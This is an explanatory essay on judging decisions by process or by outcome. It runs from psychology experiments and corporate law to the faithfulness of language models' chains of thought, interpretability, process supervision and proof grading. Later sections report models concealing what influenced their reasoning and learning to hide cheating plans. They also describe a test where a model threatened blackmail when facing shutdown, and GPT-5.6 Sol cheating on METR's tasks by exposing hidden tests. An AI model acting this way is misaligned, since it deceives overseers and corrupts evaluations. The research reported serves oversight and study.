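Researchers can also record what information people look at instead of relying on what they say. In the 1980s John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed a computer program called Mouselab, which displays a table of options and their features but hides the contents of every cell. Participants open the cells with a mouse, and the program records which ones they open, in what order and for how long. Psychologists call this method process tracing. People who examine one option thoroughly before turning to the next leave a different record from people who compare every option on a single feature. In experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, people under time pressure worked faster and looked at less of the information. Under severe pressure, they also moved towards comparing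 options one feature at a time.

If the four patients had to uncover the figures for the two drugs in this way, the alphabetical chooser would not need to uncover any. The other three could leave identical records, because the forgetful chooser reads about the side effects before leaving them out, and the table user needs all the figures to find the right entry. Process tracing shows what information people looked at, but researchers still have to infer what they did with it.

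In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues extended the method to planning several steps ahead. Participants chose a route of three moves through a network of circles, each holding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a circle to see its value before setting off, but had to wait three seconds after every click. There were only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks, so a participant's route alone revealed very little about the planning behind it.

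The researchers compared these clicks with a resource-rational model, which keeps looking only while the expected improvement in the route is worth the cost of another click. On average, participants scored 0.92 points less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. About 82% of their clicks explored a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with 52% for random clicking. The model best fit 45 of the 95 participants. A simpler rule, exploring the most promising route first, best fit another 41 and does nearly as well as the model in this task.

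People also adapted to the problem. When the large gains and losses were all at the first step, they tended to check the first step of several routes. When the large values were at the end, they tended to follow one route all the way before looking at another. If the experimenters let them click anywhere, they often looked at the final circles first. But when every circle was equally uncertain, people clicked in the order they would travel more often than the model did (92% of clicks, compared with 76%), although this made little difference to their scores.

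These experiments are good evidence that people's planning suits the problem they face. They are weaker evidence that people work out the value of each click, as the model does, because someone using a few well-chosen rules of thumb could click in much the same way. Having to click may also change how people plan, because it makes them wait three seconds after considering each step, which they don't have to do when planning a route in their head.

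### When results colour the judgement

Assessors who can't observe how a decision was made often judge it by its result. This can be reasonable if the result is evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey removed that justification by giving their judges all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they too judged decisions more favorably when the outcome was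 good.

In a later experiment, the more sensible choice had the worse result. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other, the mystery deck, was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck, switched to the half-red deck, and drew red again. In another, the classmate also switched, but both cards were black. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which is evidence that the mystery deck has few red ones. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them and one became less willing, while 3 became more willing to let the loser choose and 12 became less willing.

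Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation story with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are larger than in the original experiment, possibly because nobody could compare the versions and try to be consistent. However, they come from a single story.

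Only 44 of the participants said that the outcome should not affect the evaluation, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Most of the others seem to reject this principle, which Baron and Hershey took for granted, so it may be misleading to say that they failed to follow it. But their view is hard to defend, because they already knew the risk and learned nothing more from the patient's death about what the doctor could have known. Some of Baron and Hershey's students treated luck as a skill when they defended a similar view, saying that a good outcome showed that the doctor had "good luck with his decisions".

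Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities, so their result does not depend on people misjudging how likely the bad outcome had been. Baruch Fischhoff reported hindsight bias in 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of his experiment and two failures. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest effect overall.

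### Answering for process or for results

Institutions can require people to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or judge them only by the results (outcome accountability). Most real systems mix the two, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had people estimate the probability that strangers held certain attitudes. People who expected to explain how they had reached their estimates (process accountability) generally did better than those who expected to be judged only on accuracy (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to hit. Other laboratory studies had similar results, and many researchers came to favour process accountability. But a National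 Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls the findings a "confusing patchwork quilt", and Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found that having to justify the process changed neither the accuracy of people's judgements nor the strategies they used.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2017) reports on a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months. More than a thousand people estimated the probabilities of up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test, and could update their estimates at any time. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Answering for process meant following guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking how often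 similar events had happened in the past. Those who answered only for accuracy received the same guidelines but were free to depart from them.

Taken together, the forms of accountability improved accuracy. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. Forecasters who answered for process shared explanations that were more useful to other people. Those who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the outcome group. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the process group more.

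Their results do not conflict with the principle that one bad outcome doesn't make a bad decision, because luck matters less over many cases. Suppose one doctor always prescribes drug A, which cures 80% of patients, and another always prescribes drug B, which cures 60%. If each treats one patient, there is a 12% chance that only B's patient recovers and a 56% chance that both patients have the same result. If each treats 100 patients, the chance that B's doctor cures at least as many is about one in a thousand. Results are good evidence about a procedure that someone uses often, if they measure the right thing. If drug A's side effects are as bad as 30 fewer cures per 100 patients, an assessor who counts only cures will probably prefer the wrong doctor, and treating more patients won't correct the error.

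### The business judgment rule

Company directors make some decisions only once, such as whether to sell the company. Shareholders who lose money may sue them, and a court then has to assess the decision knowing how it turned out. US courts deal with this through the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision was in the company's interests. Unless shareholders rebut this presumption, the court will generally not ask whether the decision was wise. Hoffmann and colleagues write that a bad business decision in the legal sense is one that violates due care, not necessarily one that loses money.

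Hindsight bias is one reason for the business judgment rule. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts have adapted to this bias by reviewing how directors decided instead of reassessing the risks they took. Outcome bias is another reason, since people may condemn a reasonable gamble even when they know the odds. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of returning $30 million, but otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is $12 million, so a large company has good reason to invest. But such projects fail 60% of the time, and directors who had to pay for every failure would avoid them. Courts also defend the rule by arguing that judges are not experts in business.

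Two Delaware cases show how far the focus on process can go. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, well above its market price. They decided at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without studying the agreement. The state's supreme court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly. In *Caremark* (1996), by contrast, the judge wrote that directors are not liable even for a decision a court considers stupid, as long as they used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company.

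Courts examine how directors reached a decision mainly through records, such as minutes, reports and the advice the directors received. Records from the time of the decision are a better guide than explanations given years later, when directors know the result and have a strong interest in sounding careful. But directors who know what a court will look for can produce these records without thinking the decision through. After *Van Gorkom*, boards selling a company routinely paid a bank for a written opinion that the price was fair. The file may look much the same whether the directors weighed that opinion or had made up their minds before they asked for it.

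## How well builders can see how a model decides

A court that reviews the sale of a company has only the directors' records and testimony, but the builder of a machine has the machine itself. People often say that this makes its decisions transparent, which can mean three different things:

- **Access:** the builder has the program's code and every number it uses.
- **Control:** the builder can run the program again on the same case, or change the case or the program, and see what difference that makes.
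- **Understanding:** the builder knows what the parts of the program do and how they led to this choice.

A ten-line program that compares two drugs is transparent in all three ways. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much harder to understand. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its builders write a training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model writes. The builders have access to all the weights, and so does everyone else if the model is "open-weight", meaning that its weights are published. The builders also have control, since they can rerun the model as often as they like and edit its internal activity partway through an answer. But they cannot tell just by reading the weights whether a model that recommends drug A compares the two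 drugs or has in effect memorised the answer.

### The written reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. A reader would naturally take this as a record of how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons in it match what actually produced the answer.

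Now suppose the question also contains the false statement "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might write the same steps but end with 32 and not mention the false statement, so the chain would leave out the cause of the answer. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful chain must include whatever made an important difference, but it need not describe every internal calculation. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and they estimate that 217 depend on the chains being a true account of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

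### Testing with hints

The best-known test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. If the model now answers D, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

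Psychologists cannot run this test on people, who would remember their first answer. But researchers who test models have to guard against answers that change by chance, because models normally pick their words partly at random.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of the test in 2023. Before each question, they showed the models worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and defended the wrong answers in detail.

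Later models write much longer chains of thought, because their developers train them to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two of these "reasoning models". When a hint had changed the answer, about 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains and about 39% of DeepSeek-R1's included an acknowledgement of the hint. The chains that left it out were longer than those that included it, so length is not a sign that a chain is complete.

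*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on the same six kinds of hint, with the randomness turned off. Each model answered 498 questions in seven versions, one without a hint and one with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs with hints. In these cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

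Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that in all 15 models tested, the chains disclosed a preference's influence less often when the prompt only implied the preference than when it stated it. They also disclosed it less often when the preference came from a software tool than when it came from the user. This is a problem for overseeing AI agents, which get much of their information through tools.

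These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which someone suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses separate labels for chains that never refer to the hint, chains that mention it but argue for the answer on other grounds, and chains in which at least one step treats the hint as a reason. A keyword search would not distinguish the last two. Young's own keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, which he takes as a sign that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of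 what is in the chain.

Even an accurate count might not measure faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write out a good argument for D that it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then produce the answer. The chain would state the real reason for choosing D, but not what prompted the model to consider that reason. The stockings experiment raised a similar difficulty. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may exaggerate unfaithfulness, but think that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

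Another test of a chain of thought is whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. Someone who has read the calculating chooser's sums can predict that he will switch to drug B when side effects count for 30, which someone who knows only that he took drug A can't do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had one language model predict another's answers to altered questions, with and without its chain of thought. They found that larger models were not more faithful by default. Training models on this test raised a score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points, but improved predictions about more general changes to the question by only 2 points.

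### Changing the written steps

Hint tests look for causes that the chain leaves out. Researchers can also alter the chain itself and see whether the answer changes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, explain how these tests fit together. Let X be the prompt (the question and anything that comes with it), T the chain of thought and Y the answer. They expect a faithful chain to have three properties:

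- **Sufficiency:** H(Y | T) is low. Someone who has read the chain is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(X; Y | T) ≈ 0. Once someone has read the chain, the prompt gives them almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing T changes Y.

Suppose the table user looks up drug A and then writes out the expected utilities to show a friend. Her calculation is sufficient, because it ranks A highest, but not necessary, because she would have taken A even if she had made a mistake in it.

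Jia and colleagues treat an unacknowledged hint as a failure of completeness. That is right if the hint changes the answer but not the chain of thought. But if the hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument for answer D, a reader can predict D from the chain alone, so the chain may meet the definition without mentioning the hint. People can therefore agree on the results of a hint test and still disagree about whether the chain was faithful.

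The tests can also rank models differently. When hints changed the answer, Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged them 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so 54.3% of the time. Yet Qwen3-8B depended on its chains less than the DeepSeek model did on one measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without the use of its chain. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable, but they also say that the three properties are logically independent, so a model could simply do well on one and badly on another.

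How much the written steps matter seems to depend on the task. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short, reworded it and inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors, attributes the variation to difficulty. Models can also correct their own mistakes without saying so. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct length, 13 cm, when it adds up the sides. Following the written steps exactly would give the wrong perimeter.

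Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without altering any text. They reran the model 50 times from each point in its chain and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the difference it makes to this probability:

importance = P(same answer, after the step) − P(same answer, before it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. It first questioned the set-up of the problem, and the probability did not change. It then questioned the coordinates of a single point and found a wrong sign. The probability rose from about 0.52 to 0.94, so that step's importance was 0.42. The two sentences look much alike, and other language models that Du and colleagues used as judges were poor at identifying the important steps. With special training, the judges did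 well on chains that ended in a wrong answer but still did badly on chains that ended in a right one.

Steps that made a large difference were rare. They were more common on hard problems, and almost every chain for a difficult mathematics competition had at least one. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reason at greater length, did better mainly because they were likely to succeed from the first step, on problems the paper describes as "effectively solved before the response begins".

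That claim goes further than the measurements support. A step can be essential and still have a measured importance of zero if the model would nearly always have taken it. The calculating chooser always multiplies 0.8 by 90, so watching him do it does not change anyone's estimate of which drug he will take, but he could not finish the calculation without it. A high probability of success at the start may mean only that the model reliably writes the steps it needs.

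The written steps may help a model even if their apparent meaning plays no part. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained models to find routes through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a standard search algorithm. The models often found a correct route after writing invalid steps. Models trained on steps that had nothing to do with the maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and often better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But these models were trained for one narrow task, some of them on deliberate nonsense, so the result does not show that the meaning of ordinary chains of thought is also irrelevant.

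It would be convenient if correct answers at least tended to come from faithful reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested this by working out which earlier steps each step logically needs, and then measuring how far the model's prediction of that step depends on earlier text. If D₂ is the dependence on the steps it needs and D₁ is any further dependence on other steps, then

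unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Unfaithfulness, where a model's written reasons are not its real ones, was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct across math problems and questions that require several facts. It was more closely related to how uncertain the model was about its answer. So a builder who knows only that a model is usually right has little evidence that its written reasons are the real ones.

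### Looking inside the network

Builders can also study the network itself. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and mapped how strongly these influenced one another and the answer. Roughly, one route through the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Like many of the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, it gave a plausible account of how such a task is usually done.

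The model's real method combines calculating and looking things up, so it does not fit neatly with either the calculating chooser or the table user. Anyone who thinks that only the calculating chooser is rational would have to say how much a chooser can rely on a table and still be rational.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps appeared to lead to 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backward from the hint. One of the earlier steps had to equal 0.8 for the answer to be 4, so the model wrote 0.8 for that step.

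Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. A network processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, h, represents what it has worked out so far. They measured how a small change to this list at layer ℓ and token t affects the list at the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

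J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ at or after t

They could use J to calculate, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word at some point. They could then list the words whose patterns were active at any moment, whether or not the model went on to write them.

Researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in two Claude models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

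They did the same with a simple choice. They gave the model a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last result had made it happy or sad. The model then had to choose again by writing a single letter. After "happy", patterns for words like "repeat" were active and it chose A, but after "sad", patterns for words like "switch" were active and it chose B. Swapping these patterns reversed the choice in both cases. This is better evidence of how a choice came about than a person's explanation can provide, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the choice changed with it.

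Such experiments can also distinguish between different reasons for the same good behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Without intervention, the model never resorted to blackmail. But patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its restraint may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which an assessor could not have learned from the choice alone.

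These patterns cover only part of what a model does. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used information about the language in every task, but it could continue the text without the pattern it needed to answer questions.

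Gurnee and colleagues say there is much they do not understand. The patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Their method finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model relates them. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers, and they cannot predict which tasks will depend on these patterns.

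Other researchers use probes, simple statistical tools that learn to predict something about a model from its internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), as summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before it wrote any reasoning. The probes did this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and better when they could also use the internal activity at the end of the chain. But a probe may pick up information that the model does not use, so its success does not show what caused the answer.

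Researchers could settle more of the dispute about hints if they knew whether chains of thought mention a hint more often when it has a larger effect inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests this by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. Across 30 chains, the correlation between mentioning an authority's opinion and the opinion's measured effect was near zero (0.006). But the opinion had changed the answer in only nine of them. Among those nine the correlation was 0.577, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

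### Tasks that need written steps

The best argument for continuing to read chains of thought is that models cannot do some tasks without them. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it writes the next token. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, where people can read it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

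Researchers can test this by making a hint hard to decode. For example, the hint might give the position of the suggested answer as the remainder when a long sum is divided by 4. A model that cannot do the sum silently has to write it out to follow the hint, so its written reasoning shows that it used the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats the experiment with eleven models and adds other kinds of puzzle. Whether written steps are needed depends on both the model and the puzzle. The models also tended to write out their reasoning even when they could have followed the hint silently. However, nobody had told them to hide it, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they had a reason to.

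Gurnee and colleagues found further evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer. When they suppressed the patterns that a model can put into words, it did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer immediately. It did better if it could write out its reasoning, apparently because the text held intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep internally.

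A chain of thought can also be useful without matching the internal process exactly. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that someone watching for dangerous behaviour only needs the chain to contain reliable signs of it. But a model may need its written steps and still leave out something that influenced them, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* warns against assuming that written reasoning is safe to rely on because the model needs it. Future models may also be harder to read. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model in training for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to hide those plans and keep cheating.

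The choice between the two drugs is easy enough for a large model to make without writing anything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order before it wrote its answer. If such a model writes that drug A is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70, it may be recording its calculation or defending a choice it has already made. It is more likely to need the written sums if it has to combine dozens of ratings of side effects. A builder can check whether the model is using them by changing a written subtotal enough to favour drug B, letting the model continue from there, and seeing which drug it recommends.

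## Whether machines should be graded on results or on process

Although builders can rerun a model and edit its reasoning, most AI researchers still judge models by their results. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a problem this causes with language models. Developers train a model to predict the next token, but people judge its text as they would judge a person's speech, so a model can be very good at prediction and still seem irrational to its readers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore want developers to align the goals they use in training with those they use in testing.

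Developers can train a model further by rewarding some responses more than others, but they have to decide what earns the reward. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step towards it. Testers face the same choice when they decide what counts as a success.

### Right answers from faulty steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. One problem asks how many masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A language model gave the right answer, 12, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

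The version that relied most on outcomes wrote its own solutions and then trained on the ones that reached the right answer. The process-based version trained to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The researchers took each version's most common answer from 96 attempts, and also tried using a second model, called a reward model, to choose among the attempts. In the results below, the reward model had learned only from whether final answers were right.

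| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions, with a reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people, with a reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who checked only final answers would have seen little difference between the two kinds of training, but the first kind led to more faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty steps are rough estimates from people's ratings of 200 solutions per model. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

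Although the reward model had learned only from final answers, it unexpectedly agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, and with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they rewarded a model according to this reward model's scores instead of for right answers, the share of right answers with a faulty step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. An assistant, for example, may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

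Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried harder problems at OpenAI and collected far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single doubtful step can greatly lower a long solution's score because the process-trained reward model multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps with probabilities of 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but if one of those probabilities drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.13. When this model chose among many attempts at each of 500 problems, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes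 and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

Process supervision therefore did better even when judged by outcomes. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to process feedback containing more information, since being told only that a long solution is wrong doesn't show where it went wrong. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Both experiments also used models that are now several generations old.

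Uesato and colleagues think outcome supervision suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. For example, an engineer can score a computer chip's layout by its size and power consumption without knowing how to design a better one. Process supervision is expensive because it requires people who understand the steps, but it can remove some incentives to tamper with the measure. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction gains by steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in their tastes don't increase the reward for that action.

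### Grading the proof as well as the answer

Mathematics tests often check only the final answer, because a computer can do that quickly. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive numbers a and b. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C cannot be more than 2, and 2 is the right answer. But this one case doesn't prove that the inequality holds for all a and b when C is 2. A proof is that (√a − √b)² is never negative, so a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

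Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a test called IneqMath from 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. One language-model judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for generalising from a special case, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five judges.

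Scores fell sharply among the 29 models tested on IneqMath when their solutions were graded as well as their final answers. OpenAI's o1 answered 62.5% of the problems correctly, but only 8.0% of its solutions passed every judge. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop on IneqMath's project page, from 71.5% to 6.0%. Later models on the IneqMath leaderboard vary widely. GPT-5 fell from 66.5% to 47.0%, while Grok 4, which had the highest score for final answers, fell from 76.0% to 8.0%. In February 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was from August 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best current models perform.

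Almost none of Grok 4's solutions contained a calculation error, but only 14% passed the judge that checks for logical gaps, compared with 69% of GPT-5's. That judge seems reliable, since its verdicts matched people's labels 96% of the time on a set of practice problems. However, it is given only the submitted solution, and a model may work through a step in its chain of thought and then leave it out of a short answer, as students do. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether a model can present a proof, which is what someone who asked for a proof wants, but a weaker measure of how the model found the answer.

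By 2026 researchers were also grading complete university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked proofs by five leading models. The models did almost perfectly where a standard method exists, but very unevenly across related areas of discrete mathematics. *QEDBENCH* also warns that basing rewards only on whether a proof is right ignores partial understanding and might encourage proofs that look rigorous but are not.

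Experts are expensive, so researchers would like models to grade proofs instead. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measures how accurately models do this and how consistent their grades are when they grade the same proof again. On a set of olympiad proofs scored from 0 to 7, lowering the passing score from 7 to 6 changed both measures for most of the models. A grader's reliability therefore depends partly on how much a small flaw should count.

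A formal proof checker avoids this problem. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so confident prose has no effect on it. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks 3,015 exercises into 26,116 separate steps for models to prove in Lean, and compares their success on single steps with their success on whole theorems. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The two scores could differ a great deal. An exercise has about nine steps on average, and a model with an independent 90% chance of proving each one would complete all nine only 39% of the time:

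0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof but not how a model produced it, so it accepts a valid proof whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from a textbook.

### One model with three scores

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had to decide how much process should count when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

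GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

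| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which its success rate is 50%, and the estimate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in four attempts, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 4/10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure, 4/7 = 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 7/10 = 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore too long for the model under the first method but not under the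 other two. If a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, the three estimates of its time horizon can differ widely.

The three ways of scoring cheating also measure different things. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual practice, measures how often the model does the task as set. This may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is meant to show how well the model does when it doesn't cheat. But this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and if a model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining attempts will make it look too capable. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model would satisfy someone who looks only at the score.

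The scores alone would have given only the last of these figures. To get the others, METR had to examine how the model reached its results. To judge what the model could do, it also had to consider other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions because of their review.

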